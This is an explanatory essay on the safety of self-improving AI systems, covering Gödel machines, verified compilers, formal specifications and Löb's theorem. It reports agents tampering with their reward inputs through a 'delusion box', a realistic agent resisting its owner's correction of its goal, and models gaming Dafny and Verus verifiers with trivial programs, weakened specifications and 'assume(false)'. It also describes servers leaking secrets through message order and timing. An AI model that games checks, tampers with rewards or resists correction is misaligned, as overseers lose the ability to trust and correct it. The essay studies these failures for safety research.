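Unlike score-based gates, the theorem accounts for how a change will affect later versions. A flaw that a benchmark misses can influence later proposals, as the inherited instruction to skip security checks did. In a Gödel machine, the utility of switching depends on everything the new version will do, including the rewrites it will accept, so a bad influence on later versions counts against a change from the start. To take account of this, the machine has to reason about proofs that its successor will accept. Löb's theorem makes this difficult because it limits what a formal system can prove about the reliability of its own proofs.

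### When seizing the reward is an improvement

The optimality theorem holds for any utility function the designers can formalise, good or bad. In the usual formula, utility is the reward the machine receives, which is a proxy for what the designers want. A Gödel machine could therefore prove that tampering with its reward is an improvement.

Schmidhuber considered whether the machine might replace its utility function with a "bogus" one that assigned enormous rewards. It would not, because it would first have to prove that the replacement was useful according to its present utility function, and rewards assigned by the new function don't add to utility under the present one.

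A Gödel machine can increase its reward by taking control of the reward's source. In one of Schmidhuber's sample axioms, the machine gains 3 units of reward whenever two particular bits of memory are "11". The example assumes that only external inputs can change those bits, so the software can't write "11" there directly. But the machine's outputs may control a robot, which may be able to reach the wire that carries the input.

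Suppose 1,000 steps remain and honest work produces "11" once every ten steps, for a total of 300 units. Rewiring the input would take 50 steps and produce "11" at every step after that, for a total of 950 × 3 = 2,850 units. If the environment axioms describe the wiring, the machine may be able to prove the target theorem for a rewrite that takes over the input, even if all the axioms are true and every step of the proof is valid. Making the axioms more accurate wouldn't prevent this and might make the proof easier to find.

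Schmidhuber also noted that in some "uninteresting" environments the machine gets the most reward by becoming dumb. If the best strategy is to repeat one rewarding action forever, the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. A machine that controls its own reward has put itself in such an environment.

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied the problem with a "delusion box", which sits between an agent and its environment and can alter the agent's observations before they arrive. The agent chooses the program the box runs. At first the box passes everything through unchanged, but a reinforcement-learning agent can program it to report the maximum reward, 1, at every step.

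How sure must the agent be that the box exists before it tries this? Let P be the probability that the agent assigns to the box, and let r be the average reward it expects without using it. Trying the box is worth at least P, since the agent gets a reward of 1 if the box exists. Leaving it alone is worth at most

P × r + (1 − P) × 1,

on the generous assumption that the agent would earn perfect rewards in a world without a box. Trying the box is therefore better whenever P is above 1/(2 − r). For an agent that expects an average reward of 0.5, this threshold is 2/3. For one that expects 0.9, it is about 91%. An agent that does well honestly may need more evidence, but the threshold is below 1 unless its honest reward is already perfect.

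Ring and Orseau point out that a Gödel machine would not prevent the agent from using the box. The machine accepts a change if it can prove that the change will raise expected reward, and using the box does raise expected reward.

Replacing reward with another goal doesn't necessarily help. Ring and Orseau also considered an agent that aims to make certain observations and one that tries to predict its observations correctly. Both would use the box, the first to show itself the observations it aims for and the second to make its observations easy to predict. The exception was an agent that seeks knowledge, since it learns nothing about the world from observations it wrote itself. But such an agent is of limited use to someone who wants a different task done, such as cleaning a kitchen.

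Ring and Orseau then let the environment change the agent's code. In a simple case, an agent with a delusion box receives the maximum reward at every step, and only a change to its code can end this. Its best strategy is the same as that of an agent that aims only to preserve its code.

These are mostly informal arguments about idealised agents with unlimited computing power, so they don't show how soon a real system would find such a strategy. But the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents did something similar on a small scale when they removed the markers that their detector relied on.

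### Judging the future by the present goal

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues asked when an agent would want to change its own goal. In their example, an agent plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward for winning. A bug in the interface lets it enter a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1.

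Whether the agent uses the command depends on how it evaluates the future. A hedonistic agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have then. An ignorant agent uses its present utility function but assumes that it will keep acting as it does now, even after a rewrite. A realistic agent also uses its present utility function but correctly predicts how the rewritten version will act.

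Suppose the agent now earns an average of 0.5 per step and would earn 0.01 if it stopped caring about its moves. Each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, so a utility of 1 at every step has a total value of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

| Agent | Value of keeping its goal | Value of replacing it | What it does |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 | Replaces its goal |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | Either, since it sees no difference |
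| Realistic | 5 | 0.1 | Keeps its goal |

Everitt and colleagues proved that if an agent with the realistic design starts with a policy that is optimal by this standard, every later policy it adopts will also act optimally according to the original utility function in the situations that actually arise. The proof is by induction. Suppose the current version acts optimally and is considering a successor that would act worse than the original policy after some possible observation. Because the agent gives every possible observation a positive probability, choosing this successor would lower its expected utility. An optimal agent won't make that choice, so the next version is optimal too.

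The proof assumes that the agent knows what each self-modification will do. It allows harmless changes, such as faster code that behaves the same way. An earlier paper, *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), reached a similar conclusion for agents that change themselves only when they expect a strict gain.

A Gödel machine evaluates changes in the realistic way, since its target theorem uses the present utility function and takes into account what the rewritten software will do. This removes the motive to adopt an easier goal, but not the motive to tamper with the inputs. Everitt and colleagues note that their result doesn't stop the chess agent from altering the chessboard program so that it reports wins. If the agent's goal is to receive reward, it can cheat in this way without changing its goal.

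To remove this incentive too, designers could define utility by the state of the world, such as whether the kitchen is clean, instead of by sensor readings. The machine's axioms would then need to include a world model that distinguishes a clean kitchen from a blocked camera.

Even then the goal may be wrong, and a realistic agent will try to keep it. Suppose the owner of the cleaning robot notices that its utility function counts only the attic, and wants to install a corrected function that would sometimes have the robot leave the attic dirty to clean the kitchen. Leaving the attic dirty is a loss under the robot's present function, so the robot has a reason to resist the correction. Everitt and colleagues list this problem among the limits of their design. They add that an agent meant to learn its goal gradually may switch off the learning, because pursuing a later goal would lead to worse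 results by its present one.

### Why nobody has run a full Gödel machine on a realistic task

In simple environments, a Gödel machine's proofs can be short. Schmidhuber describes one in which the best strategy is to press a lever repeatedly, and it is easy to prove that the machine should stop its lengthy preparations and start pressing. Realistic tasks are much harder, partly because finding a proof can take so long. His initial searcher divides its time among all possible proof-writing programs, giving more to the shorter ones. He proved that it is slower than the best such program by at most a constant factor, but that factor can be enormous. If the best program consists of 20 instructions chosen from a set of 16, the factor is 16²⁰, or about 10²⁴. At a billion steps per second, that many steps would take about 38 million years.

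The design allows any initial searcher, and language models can now write formal proofs far more efficiently than this. But a better searcher still needs a provable theorem. The target theorem is about the machine's expected utility for the rest of its life, so the axioms have to describe the environment accurately enough to show that one version will do better than another. Uncertainty alone is not an obstacle, because the machine can reason about probabilities, but nobody knows how to write such axioms for a change to the weights of a large neural network that works with people and software. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) also attributes the practical difficulty to obtaining the model and the proof.

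There has been at least one serious attempt to build a Gödel machine. Bas Steunebrink, a researcher in Schmidhuber's group, described it in an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI's *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*, 2013). He had written a system in which a running program could inspect and modify itself at about 50 million points per second, and he considered that part of the problem solved. He was still working on how to describe the system's operation in a program that the system itself was running. It was also unclear how well existing theorem provers would work, because automated reasoning usually assumes that its subject doesn't change, while a Gödel machine has to reason about running code, including the theorem prover's own.

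More than a decade later, *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) still describes the Gödel machine as theoretical, and notes that practical systems use empirical evaluation because the proofs are intractable. As a compromise, Wu and colleagues propose requiring a statistical certificate for each change instead of a proof. Their gate tests each candidate against the current version on fresh data, and gives each test a share of a fixed error budget. With a budget of 5%, the first test may have a 2.5% chance of wrongly accepting a change, the second about 0.8%, and so on, with the shares adding up to no more than 5%. If the tests are valid, the chance that the system ever accepts a change that is not an improvement is therefore at most 5%, however long it runs.

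Accepting a change takes more evidence as the budget shrinks. By one of their formulas, about 59,000 paired comparisons are enough to give the first test a 90% chance of accepting a real improvement of two percentage points. For the hundredth test, the figure is about 126,000. Unlike a Gödel machine, the system can't rewrite this gate, because the guarantee assumes that the evaluator stays outside the system's reach.

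The certificate protects against lucky scores, but not against a flawed measure. Wu and colleagues let the gate draw its data repeatedly from a fixed pool, and note that the certificate then applies only to that pool. If the pool were the visible tests for the C compiler, the gate could correctly certify the lookup table as an improvement on the genuine compiler.

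## What a proof says when the specification is incomplete

A formal specification, like a test suite, can leave out part of the task, so a proof's value depends on how closely the specification matches the intended goal.

### What a correctness proof excludes

Call one run of a program a behaviour: the input it receives, together with what it does in response. Let B be the set of behaviours a program can produce, S the set that the specification allows, and I the set that the designers intend. A program is correct with respect to its specification if every behaviour in B is also in S:

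B ⊆ S.

The designers want the program to behave only as they intend. A correctness proof guarantees this if the specification allows only intended behaviour. If the specification also allows unintended behaviour, the program may produce it and still meet the specification.

Suppose a program should return the largest number in a list, but its specification requires only that the result be at least as large as every number in the list. For the list 3, 8, 5, the specification allows the correct answer, 8, but also 9 and 1,000. A proof that the program meets this specification rules out every answer below 8 but gives no reason to expect 8 rather than 1,000.

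How much an incomplete specification matters depends on what produces the program. A programmer who is trying to find the largest number in a list will probably write a program that does so even if the specification doesn't require it, and the proof will still catch some mistakes. A search that keeps whatever the verifier accepts tends to settle on the acceptable program that is easiest to find. A program that always returns the largest integer the computer can represent is easier to write, and to prove against the specification, than one that compares numbers in a loop. If, for example, 2 of every 100 attempts find the largest number and 10 return the constant, all with valid proofs, then 10 of the 12 accepted programs ignore the list.

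The verifier's verdict is a hackable proxy here under Skalse and colleagues' definition. Replacing a good program whose proof is unfinished with the constant program, whose proof is complete, improves the verdict but makes the program worse.

### Four kinds of faulty specification

A specification for a program usually consists of preconditions, which the input must satisfy, and postconditions, which the result must then satisfy. A good specification for the largest-number program has one precondition, that the list is not empty. It has two postconditions: the result appears in the list, and no number in the list is larger. Small mistakes in these conditions have very different effects on a proof gate.

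| Fault | Example | Effect on the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Too weak | Omits the condition that the result appears in the list | Accepts a program that always returns the largest possible integer |
| Vacuous | Assumes that the list is both empty and not empty | Accepts every program |
| Wrong | Requires that no number in the list is smaller | Accepts a program that finds the smallest number, and rejects the right one |
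| Too strong | Forgets to exclude empty lists, which have no largest number | Rejects every program |

A vacuous specification accepts any program because any statement follows from a contradiction. Suppose the assumptions include both a statement A and its negation. From A we can infer "A or Q", where Q is any statement. The negation of A rules out A, so Q must be true. If a list is assumed to be both empty and not empty, a verifier can therefore prove that the program returns the largest number, and also that it returns 7. Both proofs are valid, but neither applies to any actual list.

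People tend to notice when a specification is too strong or wrong, because it rejects good programs and someone asks why. Weak and vacuous specifications are harder to notice because they accept every good program and bad programs as well.

### Training a model on a verifier's verdict

Tan's (2026) MIT master's thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, shows what can happen when a model is rewarded for passing a verifier. The tasks were programming problems translated into Dafny, a language in which programs include preconditions and postconditions. Dafny turns a program and its specification into logical formulas, called proof obligations, and passes them to an automatic solver. For a program with a loop, the solver usually needs a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and stays true after each pass. The model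 had to write the code and any hints the solver needed, such as these invariants.

Tan trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 618 tasks and held out 265 for validation. The model made eight attempts at each training task, and training made it more likely to produce attempts that scored above the group's average. An attempt scored 1 if it compiled and Dafny verified it, 0.1 if it only compiled, and 0 otherwise. Attempts that changed the preconditions or postconditions, or used certain commands that switch off the proof, also scored 0, so the model couldn't raise its score by tampering with the specification in the most obvious ways.

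The average validation score rose from 2.2% of the maximum to a peak of 58.1%, and ended at 53.9%. Programs that compiled but failed verification earned partial credit, so these scores are not pass rates. At the peak, Dafny must have verified between 53.4% and 58.1% of the programs, depending on how many of the others compiled.

Tan then read the model's logged answers to five of the validation tasks. In one, called Cowbell Packing, the program received two integers and a list of numbers, and the only postcondition was that the result be at least 0. The model's program was a single instruction that set the result to 0, and Dafny correctly verified it. If the right answer for some input is 7, then I contains only 7, while S contains every integer from 0 up.

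Another task asked for the remaining area of a farm with sides a and b. Its specification defined a helper function that computes ab − a − b + 1, and required the result to equal the helper's value. The model's program called the helper. Tan counts this as specification hacking too, but if the formula is right, the program gives the right area for every farm. The exercise failed as training, because it was supposed to teach the model to work out a solution. The cowbell program is more worrying for a proof gate, because it is useless and has a valid proof.

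Five tasks are too few to estimate how much of the improvement came from gaming, and Tan presents them only as a diagnosis. Another reason to suspect the data is that Tan's training and validation sets probably included tasks that had failed a quality check. The tasks came from the benchmark of Bursuc and colleagues, who translated 883 problems from the same source into Dafny and kept 677 after checking their quality. Tan's two sets add up to exactly 883.

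The training method itself also favours weakly specified tasks. It compares attempts at the same task, so it learns nothing when all eight get the same score. Ignoring the credit for compiling, if each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that a group contains both successes and failures is

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸.

If a model can solve a task honestly 1% of the time, the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds is about 8%. If a weak postcondition raises the success rate to 20%, that chance rises to about 83%. The model then learns from the weakly specified task about ten times as often, and mostly learns the shortcut.

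To get better tasks, Tan filtered the benchmark's full set of 2,334 Dafny tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 rated each task's difficulty, how faithfully its specification matched the problem's description, and how much of the solution the specification revealed. The filter kept 1,149 tasks, including only 29% of those from the first experiment's source and 58% of the rest. These figures don't measure how many specifications were faulty, because the filter also removed tasks that were too easy.

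On the filtered tasks, the same kind of training reached a held-out score of 24.7% and then fell to 9.7%. A later system verified 31.1% of the held-out tasks, up from 5.4% before its training. The rise from 9.7% to 31.1% can't be credited to any one improvement, because the later system used a 30-billion-parameter model, made up to four attempts per task and saw Dafny's error messages between attempts. The measures also differ, since only the 9.7% includes partial credit. The error messages seem to have helped less than one might expect, since 87 of the 90 successes in a set of logged validation runs came on the first attempt.

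The low scores after filtering fit the idea that weak specifications had inflated the original 58.1%, although the filtered tasks were also harder by design. Tan concludes that the data are in effect part of the reward. Cleaning them made success more meaningful but rarer, so the model had less to learn from.

### When the system writes its own specifications

Tan's model had to accept the specifications it was given. A system that writes its own specifications has more room to game the verifier. Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck (2024) found this when they built *AlphaVerus*, a self-improving loop whose gate includes a verifier. AlphaVerus uses a language model to translate Dafny programs into Verus, a tool for verifying Rust programs. The model writes the specification, the code and the proof. Translations that pass the gate become examples in the model's prompts in the next round, so the system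 improves without changing the model's weights.

The verifier can't check whether a translated specification still describes the original problem, so Aggarwal and colleagues added a three-part critique stage. A list of rules rejects programs that use known tricks, a language model compares each translation with its source, and an "exploit model" tries to satisfy the new specification with a trivial program, such as one that returns an empty array. If a trivial program passes, the system discards the translation.

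With the critique stage in place, AlphaVerus translated about 45% of a set of 562 programs. On a separate set of programming problems with specifications written by people, the accepted examples helped raise the share that the model could solve and verify from 11.8% to 32.9%.

The researchers then ran the loop on 100 programs without the critique stage. The number of verified translations rose quickly, but mostly because the model had learned to write "assume(false)". Human programmers use this command while debugging to make the verifier skip part of a proof. It adds a false statement to the assumptions, which makes everything after it vacuously true. At first only one program contained the command, but after that program became an example for later rounds, the model began to use it everywhere, and the number of genuine translations levelled off.

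Banning the command didn't solve the problem. The model then left small gaps in its specifications and used rarer debugging commands, including one that permits infinite loops. It drifted this way even though every accepted change had passed a formal verifier. The experiment is small, and an obvious rule would have caught the most common trick, but it shows how quickly one wrongly accepted change can spread when the system learns from its own output.

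The full critique stage doesn't seem to have caught everything either. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EXVERUS*, wanted to test a proof-repair system on translations from AlphaVerus, but found that many of the tasks had tautological (always true) preconditions and postconditions. A tautological postcondition is a serious fault because it requires nothing of the result, while a tautological precondition only leaves the input unrestricted, which is harmless by itself. To filter the tasks, Yang and colleagues had a language model judge each one five times, with slightly different prompts, and kept 67 by majority vote.

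### How often specifications are faulty

People and models both write faulty specifications. Bursuc and colleagues inspected successful solutions and estimated that about 9% of the specifications were too weak. They judged that another 15% were poor translations of the original problem. So roughly a quarter of the programs they inspected had a valid proof of something other than what was intended. Many of the faults in Verus came from translation, for example of specifications for arithmetic on very large numbers, while some weak specifications in Lean had been weak in the original source. The researchers don't regard a trivial solution to a weak specification as cheating, and describe these tasks as valid but different from the ones intended.

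The sample was small, with five successes for each combination of language and source. It also contained only successes, which are likely to over-represent weak specifications because those are easier to satisfy. Suppose that 3% of all specifications are so weak that a model always meets them, and that it succeeds on 30% of the rest. Out of 1,000 tasks, it solves 30 weak ones and 291 others, so weak specifications account for about 9% of the successes. The rate among all specifications may therefore be well below 9%. However, a proof gate lets through only the successes, so the rate among successes is the relevant one for a gate.

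Bursuc and colleagues reported one large group of the benchmark's Lean tasks separately because its specifications were weaker and allowed more trivial solutions. GPT-5 solved 38.0% of that group and 17.9% of the other Lean tasks. Weak specifications may explain only part of this gap, because the two groups also differ in other ways.

### Keeping the model from changing the question

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, built an audit to catch models that weaken the specification they were given. It extracts the specification from each submitted program and compares it with the original, clause by clause. The audit allows changes in layout or comments, but it fails a submission that weakens a postcondition, adds a precondition or drops a clause. It also checks for commands that make the verifier accept a statement without proof.

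The audit's result overrides the verifier's. A complete proof of the original specification scores between 2 and 3 points, and an honest but incomplete attempt scores between 0 and 1. A program that verifies only because the model changed the specification scores between −1 and 0, and one that assumes what it should prove scores −2 or less. Submitting nothing scores −1.5, so the model does better by giving up than by assuming what it should prove.

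This worked well against the tricks it covered. On a set of Dafny tasks, between 10% and 45% of submissions failed the audit at the start of training, depending on the model's size. The failure rate fell for every model and ended near zero for the largest, a 35-billion-parameter model. On held-out tasks, that model's rate of verified programs that also passed the audit rose from 66.1% to 93.5%.

In one case, the specification was impossible to satisfy. The model detected this and added an assumption that made the proof possible, and the verifier reported that every obligation had been met. The audit caught the assumption, and on its next turn the model considered whether a differently worded one would pass. An overly strong specification can therefore be unsafe, because if it can't be satisfied, cheating is the only way to succeed. Ma and colleagues also point out that the search for forbidden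 commands finds only those on its list, while the comparison of specifications doesn't depend on anyone foreseeing a particular trick.

The audit leaves even a flawed specification unchanged. If Tan's cowbell task were audited, the program that returns 0 would get full marks.

A specification can also describe the wrong object. In another experiment, the model had to fix a reported bug in a real software project. It submitted a patch along with a separate, verified program that modelled the behaviour the fix should produce. At their best, the verified programs passed in 88.1% of held-out cases, while the patches passed the project's hidden tests in 72.5%. The proof covered only the separate program, not the patch, so Ma and colleagues treat the tests as the main measure of whether the bug was fixed.

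### Leaks that no single answer reveals

The cowbell program's fault shows up in a single run, since 0 is plainly the wrong answer. Other faults appear only when we compare runs. Chlipala gives the example of a company's email server. An employee asks for the messages in their inbox, and the specification lets the server list them in any order. This allows the server to save time by listing messages in the order they are stored on disk, but it also allows the server to choose the order according to what is in the boss's inbox.

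Ten messages can appear in 3,628,800 orders. By choosing the order, the server could encode the answers to 21 yes-or-no questions about the boss's mail in a single reply, and anyone who knew the code could read them. The specification allows each of these replies, and the designers would have been happy with any one of them. Since none of these behaviours lies outside I, removing bad behaviours from S one at a time would never fix the problem.

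The designers want the employee to see the same thing in any two runs that differ only in the boss's inbox. Computer scientists call this relation between runs noninterference. A specification can state it directly, or it can fix the order of the messages, say by date with a rule for ties, so that the server can return them in only one order.

Even then, the server can leak information through delay. It might return the right messages in the right order but take longer when the boss has more mail. A specification that covers only the content of the reply allows this. The designers can count response time as part of what the employee sees and require it to be the same in both situations. The timing of the server's internal steps could still leak information, though. A spy who rents space on the same cloud computer may be able to detect when the server writes to memory, even if the total response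 time never changes.

A proof can be valid relative to each of these specifications. The specifications fail because their designers left out something that an observer can measure, and it is hard to be sure that a list of such things is complete. Human attackers have found many of these "side channels" in real computers. An optimiser wouldn't need to be malicious to use one if doing so improved its score.

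A self-improving system needs some freedom to improve, so removing all of the server's freedom would defeat the purpose. As a compromise, Chlipala suggests that designers define a menu of fully determined ways to behave, each of them safe, and let the system pick one. The email server might choose between ordering by date and ordering by sender, but couldn't switch between them depending on the boss's mail. Chlipala's work uses a similar idea to prove that a compiler doesn't introduce timing leaks. The approach depends on whether designers can tell which options are safe, which is much easier for the order of emails than for, say, a plan to run a factory.

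### Checking the specification itself

No proof can show that a specification matches an intended goal nobody has written down. Designers can still look for faults in the specification, using different checks for different faults.

One way to find weak specifications is to test them against bad programs, as the exploit model in AlphaVerus does. If a clearly wrong program satisfies the specification, the specification is too weak. If every bad program fails, the specification may still accept one that wasn't tested, so it helps to include subtle mistakes as well as trivial programs. For example, a sorting specification might reject a program that always returns an empty list but accept one that drops one copy of a repeated number.

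The optimiser may also search harder than the tester. Aggarwal and colleagues had their exploit model generate 32 attempts per specification. Tan's first experiment made about 200,000 calls to the verifier, or more than 220 per task. If each attempt has a 1% chance of finding a particular shortcut, 32 independent attempts will find it about 28% of the time, and 220 will find it about 89% of the time, so a specification could easily pass the test and then fail in training. Testers should search at least as hard as the system the specification is meant to constrain, which becomes difficult if that system is more capable than any they can test with.

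Testing a specification with correct programs is also useful. If a program known to be correct fails verification, the specification is too strong or wrong, or the proof is missing something. Ma and colleagues ran the reference solutions for each of their evaluation sets through the verifier and discarded the tasks that failed, which removed 14 of 106 tasks from one set. A single input that satisfies all the preconditions is enough to show that they are not vacuous, though several realistic inputs are better.

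For some tasks, designers can prove that the specification allows only one answer. One problem used to evaluate AlphaVerus was to remove the duplicates from a sorted list. Its specification required that the output be strictly increasing, that every number in the output appear in the input, and that every number in the input appear in the output. Only one list meets all three conditions, so a program can't take a shortcut by returning a different list. The specification of the largest-number program also passes this check once it includes both postconditions. But the check doesn't catch a wrong specification, such as one that describes the smallest number instead of the largest, because that answer is also unique. It also doesn't apply to tasks with many good answers, such as writing a useful tool.

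Language models can check thousands of specifications by comparing each one with a description of the task in ordinary language. Bursuc and colleagues checked their translations this way. The method catches crude faults, such as a postcondition replaced by "true", but it missed others that they later found by hand. Repeating the check, as Yang and colleagues did, reduces random errors but not errors that a model makes every time.

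Another option is to have two people write specifications independently and accept only programs that meet both. If each author has a 10% chance of forgetting a certain condition, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that both forget it is 1%. In practice the chance is probably higher, because a condition that seems too obvious to mention will seem so to both authors. If models write the specifications instead, they may also make similar mistakes when trained on similar data. Comparing the two specifications is still useful, because any behaviour that one allows and the other forbids shows that at least one author made a mistake or that they understood the goal differently.

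Human review is probably still the best check on whether the specification captures what people want, but it is slow and gets harder as specifications grow. Tan mentions a project to formalise a major result in modern mathematics, in which a team of experts took a month just to translate the statement of a key theorem into Lean. The median specification in Ma and colleagues' tasks based on real software projects was 117 lines long, compared with 16 for their Dafny tasks. Reviewers must also notice missing conditions, which they can't find by checking each line that is there. Showing them the strangest program that meets the specification may help, since most people would see at once that a packing program shouldn't always return 0.

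Finally, designers can keep ordinary tests as a second check. Some tasks in the benchmark of Bursuc and colleagues include tests hidden from the model, which designers can run on a program after the verifier accepts it. A few examples with known answers would have exposed the cowbell program. Tests lack some of the appeal of proof because they cover only a sample of inputs, but they can catch a mistake in the specification that no proof would reveal.

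### Specifying only what must not happen

Advocates of proof gates can answer much of this by pointing out that a specification doesn't have to capture the whole intended goal. It may be enough to forbid a few serious harms, such as deleting a user's files, sending data to an unapproved address or changing the gate. Let F be the set of forbidden behaviours. The proof then only needs to show that B and F have no members in common.

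This specification is much easier to write. It also has an advantage over a score, because more optimisation can't push the system into F if the proof is right. The system may still do too little, do it badly or game every other measure, but it will not delete the files. The guarantee is useful even when people agree only about what the system must never do.

But F has to include every route to the harm. The email server can obey a rule never to include the boss's messages in an employee's list and still leak their contents through the order of the list or the length of a delay. Similarly, a system forbidden to delete files might overwrite them with zeros. The designers still have an incomplete specification, although the problem is narrower and security researchers have studied it for decades.

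A prohibition also doesn't make a system useful, since a program that does nothing satisfies it. To get useful work, designers have to combine the prohibition with some measure of performance, and the system can game that measure in any way that stays outside F. If a harmful shortcut scores well and falls just outside F, optimisation will tend to find it. Prohibitions work best when designers can extend F to include a wide margin of harmless behaviour around the harm, and can accept losing any useful behaviour within that margin.

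The reply is therefore strongest for harms that designers can describe in terms of the computer itself. A rule that a program may write only to one folder is short, and a reviewer can understand all of it. It also covers deletion, overwriting and any other damage to files elsewhere, without listing them. A rule against harming people can't be stated in those terms, because it needs a world model.

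## Carrying a guarantee from one version to the next

A rule that a program may write only to one folder is of little use if the next version can ignore it. In a self-improving system, a guarantee has to survive every accepted change. A gate with even a small chance of error can't ensure this for long, because the risk adds up over many rounds.

A proof by induction covers every version without weakening in this way. It shows that the first version has the property, and that any version with the property always produces a successor that has it too. How hard the second part is to prove depends on what the system does. It is fairly easy for a compiler, but a theorem of logic is an obstacle for an agent that acts on proofs it finds itself.

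### A compiler that compiles itself

A compiler is correct if the machine code it produces always behaves as the source code specifies. A compiler is also a program with source code, so it can compile itself.

Let c₀ be a correct compiler that already runs on some machine, and let K be the source code of a compiler that someone has proved correct. Running c₀ on K produces a new compiler, c₁ = c₀(K). Because c₀ preserves the behaviour of the programs it compiles, c₁ behaves as K specifies, so c₁ is also correct. The same argument with c₁ in place of c₀ shows that c₂ = c₁(K) is correct, and so on for any number of rounds. Programmers can also change K between rounds, for example to add an optimisation, as long as they prove the new version correct.

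Chlipala, who argued for using proof as a fitness function, points out that the original proof of correctness may involve specialised mathematics about what programs mean, but every later step uses only the fact that the compiler preserves behaviour.

CakeML is a verified compiler for a dialect of the programming language ML. Its developers defined the compiler as a mathematical function in HOL4, a proof assistant for higher-order logic, and proved it correct there. To compile the compiler with itself, they first had to translate that function into an ML program. They used a tool from *Proof-Producing Synthesis of ML from HOL* (Myreen and Owens, 2012), which translates functions in higher-order logic into ML programs and proves that each program computes the right function. They then ran the compiler on its own source code inside HOL4, which produced machine code and a theorem that this code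 implements the compiler.

CompCert, the best-known verified compiler, can't compile itself because it compiles C but is written in the language of the proof assistant Rocq. Fiat Cryptography can't compile itself either, because it compiles only a small part of Rocq's language, and that part isn't expressive enough to write the compiler in.

Self-compilation alone produces little self-improvement. If the compiler always gives the same output for the same input, then c₁ and c₂ both compute the function that K describes. They therefore translate K into the same machine code, so c₃ is identical to c₂ and the process stops after two rounds. It can go further if the compiler searches among possible translations until it reaches its time limit. A faster version then examines more candidates and may find a still faster translation of itself.

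In 2026 Chlipala proposed a compiler of this kind as a challenge problem. It should compile itself, search large spaces of alternative programs on many processors at once, and come with a proof that it is correct and meets whatever other requirements turn out to matter. Existing verified compilers do little searching or parallel processing. Chlipala considers the problem a good test for AI safety because people have used compilers to improve compilers for decades, and a correct compiler is much easier to define than a safe AI system.

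A source program has many correct translations, and a compiler that searches for one must be free to choose among them. If many companies send their confidential code to the same compiler, it could encode one company's secrets in the translations it chooses for another, much as the email server could in the order of its messages. Each translation would still be correct, so the induction would hold for every version despite the leak. The induction also depends on its starting point, c₀, and a backdoor there could pass to later versions too.

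### A theorem prover that replaces its own checker

Unlike a compiler that compiles itself, Milawa, a theorem prover developed by Jared Davis, changes the procedure that checks proofs about it. *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* (Davis and Myreen, 2015) describes how Milawa replaces its proof checker with more powerful ones, each time relying on a proof that the outgoing checker has accepted.

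The original checker accepts only proofs in which every step uses one of the logic's basic rules, so even trivial inferences take several steps. To get from "A or B" to "B or A", a proof first adds "not A, or A", which the rules always allow. It then uses a rule that combines "A or B" with "not A, or C" to give "B or C". With A in place of C, the result is "B or A". A checker that accepted the swap as a single step would allow much shorter proofs.

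A user can install a new checker with the "switch" command. Before Milawa makes the switch, the user must prove that whenever the new checker accepts a proof of a formula, there is a fully detailed proof of the same formula that the original checker would accept. Davis and Myreen call this the fidelity claim. The claim is about the new checker's definition in the logic, but the machine runs a compiled program, so Milawa creates that program from the same definition.

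The argument for safety is again by induction. Suppose the current checker accepts only formulas that the original could prove, and it accepts the fidelity claim for a new checker. Then the original could prove that claim too. If the original logic is sound, meaning it proves only true statements, the claim is true, so the new checker also accepts only formulas that the original could prove.

Milawa goes through ten such switches, from level 1 to level 11. Level 2 adds 26 rules, including the swap. The proof of its fidelity claim involved 4,188 theorems and took up 1.7 gigabytes. At level 11, one step of a proof can apply a whole sequence of automated methods. When Davis and Myreen compared the levels on one moderately difficult theorem, they couldn't construct the level 1 proof even with more than 25 gigabytes of memory.

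| Level of checker | Size of proof (millions of memory cells) | Time to check |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 8,289 | 8.7 hours |
| 7 | 222 | 31 minutes |
| 11 | 27 | 2.7 minutes |

The fidelity claim requires a new checker to be sound relative to the old one, but not complete. Davis and Myreen note that even a checker that rejected every proof would be safe to install. However, it could never be replaced, because it would reject any proof of the fidelity claim for a new checker.

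The later checkers can prove only formulas that level 1 could prove with enough time and memory, so Milawa gains speed but no logical strength. The sequence of switches also doesn't show that level 1 is sound. To establish that, Davis and Myreen used a separate theorem prover, HOL4. They proved that the logic is sound, that the 1,700 lines of code at Milawa's core follow it, and that the software running this code executes it correctly, down to the level of machine instructions.

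### A successor that acts on its own proofs

The programmers of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion, didn't know which moves it would make. The article *Vingean reflection* explains that they relied on a more abstract belief that it was trying to win and would do so effectively, which they based on how the program searched through possible games.

An agent that builds a more capable successor is in the same position. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares's argument that an agent can't predict such a successor's actions in detail, because it would then already be as smart as the successor, so it has to reason about those actions in general terms. They call this Vingean reflection, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. One way to do it is to prove that all the successor's actions will be safe without working out what they will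 be.

Here is a small example, based on a problem in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). An operating system may rewrite its own code but must never overwrite a certain file. Version 1 takes an action only after finding a proof that the action leaves the file intact. It writes its proofs in a formal system T, a set of axioms and rules that can express facts about arithmetic, programs and proofs. Version 2 would follow the same rule and use the same T, but it finds proofs faster. Before installing version 2, version 1 needs to prove that it is safe. The natural argument goes as follows:

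1. Version 2 takes an action only if it has a proof in T that the action is safe.
2. If there is a proof in T that an action is safe, then the action is safe.
3. Therefore every action that version 2 takes is safe.

Version 1 can prove the first statement by analysing version 2's code. It can't prove the second in T, though the statement seems harmless because version 1 already relies on T for all its own decisions.

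The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □P for the statement that T proves P. The statement □P → P then means "if T proves P, then P is true". Löb's theorem is:

If T proves □P → P, then T proves P.

In other words, T can prove that its proofs of P are reliable only if it can already prove P itself.

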